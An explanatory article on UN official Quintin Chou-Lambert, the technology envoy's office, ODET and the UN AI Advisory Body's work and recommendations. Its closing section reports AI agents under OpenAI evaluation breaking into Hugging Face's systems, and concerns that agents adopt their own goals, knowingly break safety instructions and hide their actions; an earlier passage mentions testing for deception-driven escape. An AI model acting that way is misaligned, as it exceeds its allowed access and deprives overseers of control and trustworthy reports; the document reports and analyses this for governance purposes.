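# Quintin Chou-Lambert: UN technology official and the High-level Advisory Body on AI

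## Career, education and the UN office

Quintin Chou-Lambert is a United Nations official who has served as Senior Programme Officer in the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. Until the end of 2024, this office handled digital cooperation within the UN Secretariat, the organisation's administrative arm. "Digital cooperation" is the UN's term for joint work on technology policy, including AI, by governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups.

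The office matters to AI governance largely because it housed the staff of the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries, for 12 months from 26 October 2023 to recommend how to govern AI internationally. Its members served in their personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

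Since then the UN has taken on more AI work. Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, in 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a recurring dialogue on how to govern it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes world leaders arriving in New York in September 2026 with AI high on the agenda and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, due to brief the Security Council. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had just called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help to work out the details. If governments negotiate over the pace of AI development, the UN is an obvious place to do it because nearly all of them are members.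 The officials who prepare its meetings and papers would then have some influence over what governments discuss, though outsiders can rarely tell how much.

### The published biography

The known details of Chou-Lambert's career come from a short profile by the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. Chou-Lambert has a BA in Philosophy, Politics and Economics from the University of Oxford and an MSc in Violence, Conflict and Development from the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London, a university that specialises in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Neither degree is technical, but much of the work in UN technology policy consists of getting governments and institutions to agree.

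The World Economic Forum credits Chou-Lambert with over 12 years of "commercial strategy and UN experience" in cyber security, technology policy, analytics, evaluation and executive direction. At the UN, evaluation means checking whether a programme achieved its goals. Many UN bodies do this, so the term does not show where Chou-Lambert worked before. Executive direction is the UN's budget term for leading and managing a department. The profile lists no employer other than the UN and does not show how the 12 years divide between business and the UN.

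The profile also has no date, so it is unclear when the "over 12 years" of experience began. The Envoy's office ceased to exist under that name at the end of 2024. If the profile was accurate when written, it dates from 2024 or earlier, and the experience must have begun by 2012 at the latest, possibly much earlier. The profile therefore doesn't establish Chou-Lambert's present job, even though it is still online under a 2026 copyright notice.

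The public record does not seem to show Chou-Lambert's present post or any earlier UN posting, or to include any talks, panel appearances, articles or interviews by Chou-Lambert, so no argument about AI risk or AI governance can safely be attributed to Chou-Lambert. The opinions in the Advisory Body's reports belong to the experts who signed them.

"Programme officer" is a common UN title for staff who plan, run and follow up a piece of the organisation's work, and the subject of that work depends on the office. The nearest comparison to Chou-Lambert is Yu Ping Chan, who was also a Senior Programme Officer in the same office. A *Speaker profile* of Chan from the European Internet Forum describes her as coordinating and overseeing the team's follow-up to two UN initiatives on digital cooperation, along with broader advocacy and engagement and some work on other emerging technologies. Before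 that, she led the digital cooperation team in the office of a special adviser to the Secretary-General. Chan's role therefore included supervision and outside engagement, but Chou-Lambert's may have been quite different, since an office rarely needs two people doing the same thing.

### Where the Envoy's office came from

The idea of a technology envoy came from an earlier advisory group, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The panel's June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, listed what such an envoy could do. The envoy could look out for distant problems that would need cooperation or rules, coordinate groups working on shared concerns with a light touch, reinforce principles developed in other forums, and work with governments, businesses and civil society to support compliance with agreed norms. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which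 succeeded the Envoy's office, reproduces the list in its history, *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*.

The panel also suggested internal roles for the envoy, such as coordinating the technology work of UN agencies, connecting the UN's technical experts with one another and advising the Secretary-General on new technology. Another suggestion was to form partnerships to build shared digital resources for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. None of these roles included the power to compel anyone.

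Guterres responded in 2020 with the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which narrowed the job. The envoy would advise the UN's senior leaders on technology trends and act as an advocate and focal point for digital cooperation, a "first port of call" for governments, companies and civil society groups with business at the UN. That description includes nothing like the panel's suggestion about compliance with norms.

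A first port of call has some use because work on AI is spread across the UN system: the International Telecommunication Union works on technical standards, UNESCO on ethics, the human rights office on accountability and the disarmament office on military systems. The UN's AI Advisory Body complained in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), that many UN entities touch on AI governance but none covers it comprehensively. A foreign ministry with a general question about AI might therefore not know which office to contact.

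Guterres proposed both the envoy's post and an advisory group on AI in the 2020 Roadmap. The group, which became the Advisory Body, met three years later, and the envoy's staff supported its experts.

On 21 September 2020, in a General Assembly declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, member states pledged to improve digital cooperation and agreed that the UN could provide a platform for all interested groups to discuss it. Guterres followed up with *Our Common Agenda*, a programme of reforms in which he proposed the Global Digital Compact to set out shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future.

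Guterres appointed the first envoy, Fabrizio Hochschild, in January 2021. Amandeep Singh Gill took over in June 2022 with the rank of Under-Secretary-General, one of the highest in the organisation. Gill had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2016 to 2018, and then executive director and co-lead of the panel that proposed an envoy. He was also one of the 39 members of the Advisory Body, which his staff served.

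According to UN ODET, the office focused in these years on leading implementation of the Roadmap across UN entities, arranging discussion of the recommendations in the Roadmap and *Our Common Agenda*, and serving as the focal point that Guterres had promised. It also worked with the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN-convened annual meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy without negotiating binding rules.

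In June 2024, a representative of the office gave an update at a planning consultation for that forum and listed four main streams of work (IGF, 2024). One was a joint project with the UN Development Programme on safeguards for digital public infrastructure, meaning basic shared systems such as digital identity and online payments. The two organisations were drafting a framework to help countries build these systems safely and with respect for people's rights, and planned to present a first draft around the General Assembly that autumn. Another stream dealt with open source software, whose code anybody may use and change. The Advisory Body was then in the middle of its consultations, so the office was supporting an international inquiry into AI while running other projects that had little to do with it, and an official there may have spent the year on work other than AI.

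### From the Envoy's office to ODET

The Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, ended the Envoy's office in its original form. It required the Secretary-General to propose a new office "building on and incorporating the activities and resources" of the existing one. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly created ODET, which began work on 1 January 2025.

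Sources differ on whether this created a new body or renamed an old one. Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, an entry in an online guide to digital policy, dates the founding to 2022, when Gill arrived. UN ODET's *Who we are* dates it to 1 January 2025 and cites the Assembly's resolution, A/RES/79/258. Gill stayed in charge throughout, with the new title of Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

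The office's mandate changed little when it became ODET. It still advises senior UN leaders on technology, with quantum technologies now listed beside AI, and still acts as advocate and focal point. It arranges policy discussions among governments and other groups and coordinates work across the UN system, partly through joint programmes such as a Digital Cooperation Fund. The clear addition is work on the Global Digital Compact. ODET maps how the compact's commitments are to be carried out, tracks who has endorsed it and tries to keep it in line with related UN processes.

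The change in legal basis probably matters more. Guterres had created the envoy's post based on his own roadmap, and a successor with other priorities could have let it lapse. ODET is based on a General Assembly resolution, which should make it harder to close quietly. This matters because Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026.

*Digital Governance Needs the IGF More Than It Needs a New UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, questioned the need for the office and counted it among the disruptions that the Compact would bring. The worry makes sense if one values the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) for being open to engineers and campaigners as well as diplomats, because an office inside the Secretariat answers to the Secretary-General and, through the Assembly, to governments. The two are formally partners, and UN ODET lists strengthening the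 forum among its tasks. But that does not settle which of them governments will treat as the main venue, so the concern still stands on that point.

The Compact's wording suggests that many staff moved to the new office, since an office that takes over the "activities and resources" of another would normally take over many of its people too. It is reasonable to guess that Chou-Lambert moved with them in January 2025, but UN ODET's description of itself names only Gill, and the World Economic Forum still lists Chou-Lambert under the old office.

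ODET now works from New York, Geneva and Valencia. The Valencia site hosts the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, which, according to UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, connects the people and institutions working on AI governance and shares practical lessons among them. In July 2026 the office announced joint work with the African Telecommunications Union on AI skills and digital public infrastructure across Africa. Later that month, Gill called for closer international cooperation on AI at a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai, according to UN ODET's *News and Resources*.

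## How the secretariat supported the Advisory Body

The Envoy's office took on the Advisory Body's support work in October 2023. According to the terms of reference, which the Advisory Body reprinted in its final report, a small secretariat in the office would support the members' deliberations, and donors would pay for it outside the UN's regular budget. The members themselves would analyse the options for governing AI internationally, consult widely and deliver two reports, the first by the end of 2023 and the second by 31 August 2024.

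The secretariat's work is hard to distinguish from the members' work. Both reports use "we" for the members throughout, and neither the membership list nor the annexes of the final report credit any individual staff member.

### Choosing the members

Guterres selected the members, at least formally, from candidates nominated by member states or through a public call. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese lecturer and member, said at a Geneva press briefing on 27 August 2024 that some people had nominated themselves (transcript in UNOG Newsroom, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*, 2024). The United Nations counted over 2,000 nominations for 39 places. The terms of reference asked for a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. Someone had to narrow the nominations to a shortlist for Guterres. The office's staff may well have done this, but it is unclear who did.

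The body's 39 members were a mixed group. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists the co-chairs as Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The other members included the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, a Franciscan friar who works on the ethics of technology, a Pakistani digital rights campaigner and academics from Russia and China. Only five members worked for technology companies: Manyika and one each from Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and the start-up Collinear AI. At the Geneva briefing a journalist asked whether such companies were shaping the rules too much, which was a fair question because Manyika was a co-chair.

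The terms of reference provided for 38 members plus a "member Secretary", and the extra seat was probably Gill's. Because he headed the Envoy's office, he is hard to classify as either a member or staff.

### The staff and the donors

The support post with the fullest public description went to someone from outside the Envoy's office. UNU-CPR, the UN University's policy research centre, announced that Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a data scientist who headed its Anticipatory Action and Innovation programme, would be the Advisory Body's Research Lead. Her job was to coordinate research support for the members on AI risks, opportunities and governance, for the December 2023 draft and then the final report. She had earlier modelled COVID-19 for the UN's humanitarian data centre and founded a research lab on accountable AI at the University of Ottawa. A research lead can have real influence, since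 the 39 members were busy and would mostly read the material they were given. But the post, as UNU-CPR described it, gave her no say over the recommendations.

Isabel de Sola, of the Envoy's office in Geneva, moderated the August briefing, repeated reporters' questions when the microphones failed, and took requests for advance copies of the final report.

The secretariat was in the office where Chou-Lambert worked, but the available sources don't describe what role, if any, Chou-Lambert had in supporting the Advisory Body. The World Economic Forum's profile *Quintin Chou-Lambert* doesn't mention the body.

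The UN's AI Advisory Body got its money from 11 national governments, the European Union, an association of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network Fund. It thanked them for financial and in-kind help without which it could not have done its job. None of the 11 governments was African or Latin American, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Four of the donors (Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) also had an official or legislator among the Body's members. Artigas told reporters that the group was "totally independent". Nothing suggests that donors steered the text, but a group whose staff are paid for by governments is not fully independent of them.

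### The interim report

The members published an interim report in December 2023, after less than two months' work. They proposed five guiding principles and seven "institutional functions", or jobs that some international body or network of bodies should do. These included regularly assessing where AI is heading, and monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating the response to emergencies. The members mostly left open who would do each job, which was sensible given the time they had, and their proposals gave outsiders something definite to comment on.

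The interim report's imprint lists the UN's AI Advisory Body as publisher and the secretariat only as an email contact. This matches the formal division of labour but doesn't show who drafted which pages. Two members, Ian Bremmer of the consultancy Eurasia Group and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, were co-rapporteurs, the UN term for people who jointly report a group's conclusions. So members probably helped draft the report rather than only approving a text written by officials.

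### Consultations in 2024

The members had promised to consult widely before finishing, and they did most of this consultation between January and May 2024. The Advisory Body reported 18 "deep dives", sessions in which experts discussed a single subject, with more than 500 participants. Subjects included education, children, faith groups and open-source software. These totals are approximate, as counts vary slightly. At the August briefing, Ndiaye said there were 16 deep dives with over 300 experts, while Artigas said there were 18. The final report's annex lists 19 sessions on 15 subjects, with three on peace and security and two each on agriculture and standards.

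Counts of the wider round of meetings vary. Ndiaye spoke of more than 50 consultations, while the final report gives a figure of over 40 "engagements". Its annex lists 47, from a UNESCO event in Slovenia on 5 January to the AI for Good summit in Geneva at the end of May. Many were conferences that would have happened anyway, such as Davos and the Mobile World Congress. Fifteen of the 47 are labelled "Europe" and only two "Africa", even though the group criticised other AI initiatives for leaving out most of the global South. However, the labels seem to be based on venue, since a dialogue between the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the African Union is labelled "Europe".

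Two entries on the list are trips by the Envoy's office, to China from 9 to 12 April and to Brussels and Paris two weeks later. This suggests that the staff did some of the consulting as well as the logistics, although Gill may have travelled in both of his roles.

When a Reuters reporter asked at the briefing whether states had been part of the process, Artigas replied that the members had consulted independent experts and shared information with states. In the final report, the members describe "regular consultations with and briefings of Member States". The annex lists three sessions for all member states, on 12 January, 25 March and 22 April, and one for the Latin American and Caribbean group in May. Governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact during the same months, and the Advisory Body had some reason to play down its contact with them because its authority rested on its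 independence.

Outsiders also sent in more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. In *Responsible AI Governance*, Kiden, Stahl and colleagues (2024) explain how they prepared a single submission with 25 authors. They invited partners of Responsible AI UK, a research network, to fill in a survey, which drew 13 responses. They then held a video call on 22 February, where 20 people sorted ideas on a shared whiteboard under the interim report's headings. It is not clear whether members or staff read and summarised the 250 submissions. Whoever did so would have had some influence over which ideas went further.

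Meanwhile, the members held more than a hundred discussions of their own online and met in person three times, in New York, Geneva and Singapore. In Geneva in March, they met UN agencies that work on health, human rights, intellectual property, technical standards and meteorology.

### The survey of AI risks

The staff's role is clearest in two expert surveys that the Envoy's office ran at the members' request. The first, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, was open from 13 to 25 May 2024 and drew 348 respondents from 68 countries. The office built the invitation list from its own contacts and those of the members, including people who had taken part in the deep dives, and kept adding experts from regions often underrepresented in AI discussions. The members also had some influence on the questions, because the list of risks was developed from a classification in their interim report.

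Respondents estimated whether AI development and adoption would speed up over the next 18 months compared with the previous three months. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in that time, overall and in 14 areas. The UN's AI Advisory Body reported that 74 per cent expected faster technical change and 89 per cent expected faster adoption. Seventy-one per cent were concerned or very concerned about harms overall, and half had become more concerned in the previous three months.

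Respondents were most often concerned about damage to the information people rely on, for example through disinformation or impersonation, at 78 per cent. Military use by states followed at 75 per cent, and inequality from concentrated control of AI at 74 per cent. Fewer than half were concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, such as humans losing control of an AI agent, or about unintended interactions between AI systems, the two lowest-ranked areas. The question covered only 18 months, so someone who thought loss of control was five years off could have answered "not concerned".

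Women were more worried than men in every area. The gap was largest on human rights violations, where women averaged 4.12 and men 3.49. Overall concern varied little with technical background. The 127 people who reported expertise in training or developing AI averaged 3.95, and everyone else averaged 4.00.

The members called the sample strong and balanced, and it was broader than most expert polls on AI at the time, but it was not random. A random sample of 348 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. That figure doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every AI expert had a known chance of being asked, and in this survey the chance depended on knowing the right people. Half of the respondents were nationals of the UN's Western group of countries and a fifth were American, while 14 were from China and 13 from Eastern Europe. People who had just spent an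 afternoon discussing AI's effects on children or on war may also have been more worried than colleagues who hadn't.

The survey is decent evidence that many informed people in many countries shared certain worries in May 2024. It can't establish what AI experts in general believed, and it measured fear of harm rather than actual harm. The 18 months ended in November 2025, so the answers are now a record of past expectations. The members mostly used the results to make a modest argument that opinions differ by region and gender, so a narrow group would miss some people's concerns. That argument requires only some real differences between groups, although a few of the differences in the data could come from who happened to be invited.

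### The scan of AI opportunities

The second survey asked only about benefits. The Envoy's office ran it from 9 to 21 August 2024, with help from the networks of two UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and UN Trade and Development. Over 1,000 people received invitations and 121 people from 38 countries replied, a response rate of at most about 12 per cent.

Respondents rated how far they knew of specific examples of AI already doing good for economic activity, scientific discovery and most of the Sustainable Development Goals, from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (transformative impact). In richer countries, science scored 3.31 and the economy 3.00, but reducing inequality scored only 1.43. Only the 78 people who reported specific knowledge of poorer countries could rate AI's effects there, and they gave science 2.08 and the economy 2.17. Respondents also expected smaller benefits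 in poorer countries over the following three years.

The gap between rich and poor countries fits the members' argument that AI's benefits were reaching too few people. But the question measured awareness of examples, which weakens the evidence, because a clinic using AI in a rich country is probably more likely to make the news. The two surveys also can't be used to determine whether AI was doing more good than harm, because one covered harms and the other benefits, with different respondents and scales.

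The scan also closed oddly late, ten days before the deadline for the final report. Six days later, Artigas told reporters that the report would make seven recommendations. The scan could supply charts and examples, but it can hardly have had much effect on what the members proposed.

### The final report and one submission to it

The members took just under three months to write the final report, which they scheduled for release on 19 September 2024. The Advisory Body presented it as a "majority consensus" in which no member had to endorse every point. The terms of reference had invited detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, but the members themselves decided not to recommend one for the time being. Artigas explained at the briefing that Guterres would then decide whether to take their advice to governments.

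It is usually impossible to follow an outsider's idea through this process, but Apollo Research's *Interim Report* (2024), a set of comments on the Advisory Body's document of the same name, makes specific enough requests to try. Apollo is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to escape human control by deceiving users or developers. On 30 March 2024 it asked for a UN AI Observatory with three jobs:

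- The Observatory would advance the science of evaluations, meaning the systematic measurement of what AI systems can do and tend to do, by connecting researchers with funding and computing power and hosting a yearly conference.
- It would run a protected channel through which national AI safety institutes could share findings, so that companies couldn't exploit differences between countries' testing rules.
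- It would track AI harms, near misses and incidents across borders.

The members did not recommend an Observatory, but some of their proposals resembled parts of the idea. Their scientific panel would survey AI's capabilities and risks every year, and a standards exchange would keep a register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems. Governments could report serious incidents at a regular policy dialogue. This is much weaker than what Apollo wanted, because reporting would be voluntary and would cover only incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed a state's agencies, which excludes most near misses. The members also proposed a UN office to coordinate work on AI, but its mandate did not include a protected channel between safety institutes.

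The closest match is in the wording. Apollo Research wanted a "safe harbour" where researchers and governments could discuss the state of the art in evaluations. In the final report, the members wrote that the UN could offer researchers a "safe harbour" to exchange ideas on the "state of the art", with both phrases in quotation marks and no source. Finding both phrases in one sentence, used for nearly the same purpose, suggests a connection, but they are common expressions that any of the other 250 or so submissions could have contained. The overlap on incidents is even weaker evidence, because the members had already listed incident reporting among their seven functions three months before Apollo wrote. If the wording did come from Apollo, either a member or an official could have added it, and only the drafts would show which.

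## What the Advisory Body recommended and what the UN adopted

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations in its final report, and the UN has clearly acted on three of them. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, a recurring dialogue between governments, and an office that supports the panel. The Advisory Body chose not to propose an international AI agency in 2024, but it listed developments that could change its position. An incident in the summer of 2026 is relevant to one of those developments.

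### How the members saw the problem

The UN's AI Advisory Body thought it a "fool's errand" to write a complete list of AI risks, because the technology changes too fast. The members instead sorted risks by who or what could come to harm:

- Individuals can suffer from manipulation, surveillance, faulty medical systems, or unfair decisions about jobs, housing and criminal trials.
- Politics and society face discrimination against groups, disinformation, falling trust in elections and courts, and new dangers in war and policing.
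- In the economy, a few companies may gain too much power, countries may come to depend on foreign technology, and people may use AI too little as well as too much.
- The environment bears the cost of the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes.

They hoped this would push policymakers to ask who is at risk and who should be accountable. Starting from children, for example, leads to measures such as compulsory child impact assessments, which policymakers might miss under a general heading like "safety". The scheme works less well for harms without a particular victim. Losing human control of an AI system could hurt everybody, but the scheme has no separate entry for it. The members took the problem seriously elsewhere, writing that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs.

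The Advisory Body took its firmest position on AI in war. It wrote that states should not let AI choose and attack targets on its own, and that they should finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. At the time, 120 states supported such a treaty.

The Advisory Body's main complaint about existing governance was that most countries have no part in it. It counted which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none, including 48 of Africa's 54 countries but none of the 29 in the UN's Western group. The count slightly overstates the exclusion, because it omits the UN's own texts, one of which the General Assembly had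 adopted unanimously that March, and because some of the seven initiatives came from groups that are small by design. Still, countries outside all seven had little say in rules that may end up applying to their citizens.

The members found a lot of AI activity inside the UN but little order to it. A February 2024 survey of UN bodies found 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Another 27 instruments, in fields such as human rights and trade, might apply to AI. Of these, 23 were binding, but someone would still have to work out what they mean for AI.

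The members also thought that promises about AI rarely led to action. Compliance was voluntary, people harmed by AI often had no remedy, and many countries lacked the staff, data and computing power to use AI well. None of the world's top 100 computing clusters was in a developing country, though the members admitted in a footnote that most of those clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) later gave better figures, reporting that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent.

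### The seven recommendations

The members' first recommendation was a scientific panel, since governments will struggle to agree on rules if they disagree about what AI can do. It would have 30 to 50 unpaid experts and be modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses existing research rather than doing its own. Each year the experts would report on AI's capabilities, benefits and risks, and on where scientists agree. They would also publish quarterly digests on AI for development, and one-off reports when a new risk appeared.

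Governments would discuss these findings at a policy dialogue held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. One meeting might concentrate on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would present their own approaches in one part of each session and hear from companies and civil society groups in another. The members thought global governance of every aspect of AI was "impossible and undesirable", but they hoped regular talks would give unfriendly countries contacts they could use in a crisis.

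The Advisory Body proposed the standards exchange because standards bodies had not agreed on what "fairness", "safety" or "transparency" mean. They had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, and businesses told the members that inconsistent standards raised their costs. The exchange would bring the standards bodies together to keep a common register, compare their work and identify gaps, while the UN itself would write no standards. The members pointed out that a future agency could use formal safety standards as a basis for inspections.

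A capacity development network would link training centres around the world, ideally with at least one or two in each region. The centres would teach officials, offer fellowships, and lend computing time and data to researchers working on local problems. Some of that computing time could come from idle machines, though the members conceded that different kinds of hardware are hard to combine.

Much of the money would come from a global fund for AI. The members estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including services donated by companies. They knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run, so the lower figure would buy five such runs. They had in mind small and medium-sized models, such as one for training farmers in their own language. They didn't intend the fund to help poor countries compete with the leading AI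 companies, and it would be too small to do so.

Even that might be hard to fund. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports the Sustainable Development Goals in general, raised $57.7 million in 2023 from around 16 donors. The private sector had given it $83,155 in total since 2017. The members did not adequately explain how a fund that relies on corporate donations would do better.

The sixth proposal, a global data framework, concerned the data that developers use to train AI models. The members called the market for this data a "wild west", in which companies take what they can or sign exclusive deals. A body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model commercial laws, would start a process to agree on definitions, ways of recording where data came from, and model contracts. The framework would also promote data trusts, in which people pool their data and set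 terms for its use, and trustees control who gets access. It would create no new legal rights over data and need not be binding, so companies could mostly continue their existing practices.

A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six projects and advise the Secretary-General. It could borrow staff from UN agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The members suggested many tasks for its first year, including work on risk thresholds across countries and quarterly progress reports to governments. They also wanted the global fund to finance its first projects within six months of being set up.

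### The American objection

The Biden administration had rejected most of this before the Advisory Body's members finished writing. The members briefed governments on draft proposals on 25 March 2024. A month later, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) described a confidential US paper circulating among governments at the UN, in which the administration called any new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature.

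The administration mainly argued that nobody had yet shown where existing UN agencies fell short. The Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI and food security, for example, and the World Meteorological Organization could study AI in weather forecasting. It also doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions. The United States and other delegations thought that a new dialogue might duplicate the Internet Governance Forum. According to diplomats who spoke to Lynch, the UN agencies ITU and UNESCO also objected, arguing that they already did what Gill, the technology envoy, was proposing.

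Countries also disagreed about who should have power over AI governance. China wanted the UN to be the main channel, while the United States and its allies preferred arrangements that included companies and engineers alongside governments. The United States already belonged to all seven initiatives the members had counted, so it probably had less to gain than most countries from a new forum.

The "light" design in the final report deals fairly well with cost. In March the members had asked for $10 billion to start the fund, equal to ten years of funding at the top of their later estimate. They had also wanted the scientific panel to report every six months, but by September they had settled for an annual report. It isn't clear that American pressure caused these changes. By the time the US paper became public, negotiators already had a draft of the Global Digital Compact with a start-up target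 of only $100 million for the fund.

Keeping the new bodies small doesn't answer the charge that they were premature, because a small body can still duplicate existing work. The members' better reply was that no UN agency covers AI as a whole. An agency that studies AI on farms, for example, has no say over the same system in courts and armies. This argument is persuasive for the scientific panel and the office, but less so for the dialogue, since the Internet Governance Forum already discussed AI.

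The paper records the Biden administration's view in the spring of 2024. It is not a guide to the policy of the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025.

### What governments adopted

In the Compact, governments committed to creating the scientific panel, according to Onmanorama (2026). The April 2024 draft already included the panel, the fund and a new UN office for digital technology. The members published their final report in the same month that governments adopted the Compact, so their March briefing probably influenced its text more than the final report did.

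The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, and the panel's design is close to what the Advisory Body's members wanted. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Two members come from the United States and two from China, and none of them sat on the Advisory Body.

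Guterres chose the Advisory Body's members, whereas the General Assembly appointed the Panel's, which gives governments a greater stake in the Panel and more influence over it. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the Panel would need both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence to succeed. The Panel's mandate also leaves out military AI, although the experts surveyed for the Advisory Body had ranked the use of AI in war among their greatest worries.

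The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its members found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that most countries don't have the expertise to assess the most capable models. They described their findings as a "broad consensus", on much the same terms as the Advisory Body. So the Panel has been able to work despite the American worry about consensus, though scientists can agree on a broad summary more easily than on, say, the probability of a catastrophe.

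The Panel's members also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. This is a strong argument against waiting for a clearer picture before building institutions, though it doesn't show that these particular institutions are the right ones. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported.

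The members' policy dialogue became the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN scheduled the first meeting for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva and, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the second for May 2027 in New York. The meetings are about ten months apart, although the members had proposed two a year. Governments had less than a week to read the preliminary report before discussing it in Geneva, where the panel (2026) expected more than 30 of its experts to be present to explain it. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

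ODET does much of what the members wanted from an AI office. It advises and coordinates, and it runs the Panel's secretariat with staff from ITU and UNESCO, almost exactly as the members had suggested. The secretariat has no authority over the Panel's scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. But AI is only part of ODET's remit, so ODET has to divide its attention between AI and its other work.

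The later history of the standards exchange, the capacity network, the fund and the data framework is harder to establish, but governments have not necessarily dropped them. The $100 million in the draft Compact was less than a third of the lowest amount the members thought the fund would need each year.

### Whether to create an agency

The members said they did not propose an international AI agency mainly because nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor and enforce, and because governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. Some people they consulted said such powers would need a treaty first, although others wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth".

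The Advisory Body's members were wary of the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully in return for guarantees that they won't build weapons. The bargain depends on nuclear weapons being expensive and hard to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither. A more encouraging example was the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, but its members review one another, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. This weakens the argument that a treaty must come first, since an AI body could start without one and still put some pressure on countries.

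The members suggested three developments that might justify an agency: the prospect of AI systems that humans cannot control or contain; the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state; and signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the AI of 2024. An agency could then monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, check that countries kept their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The members also warned that any response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge.

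In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal by itself. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief, which it announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system that had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said that all three had now come together outside the laboratory.

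The experts concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could reliably control AI agents, especially more capable ones. They blamed poor cybersecurity in part, but they were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

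The "prospect" of uncontrollable AI is an easy condition to meet, and on a plain reading the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described something that meets it. The incident doesn't meet the condition about untraceable systems, because the agents were known to be OpenAI's. However, the Advisory Body's members offered these only as possible thresholds and gave nobody the job of declaring that one had been met. The Panel can supply evidence, but its reports may not prescribe policy, so a government that wants an agency will have to propose one.
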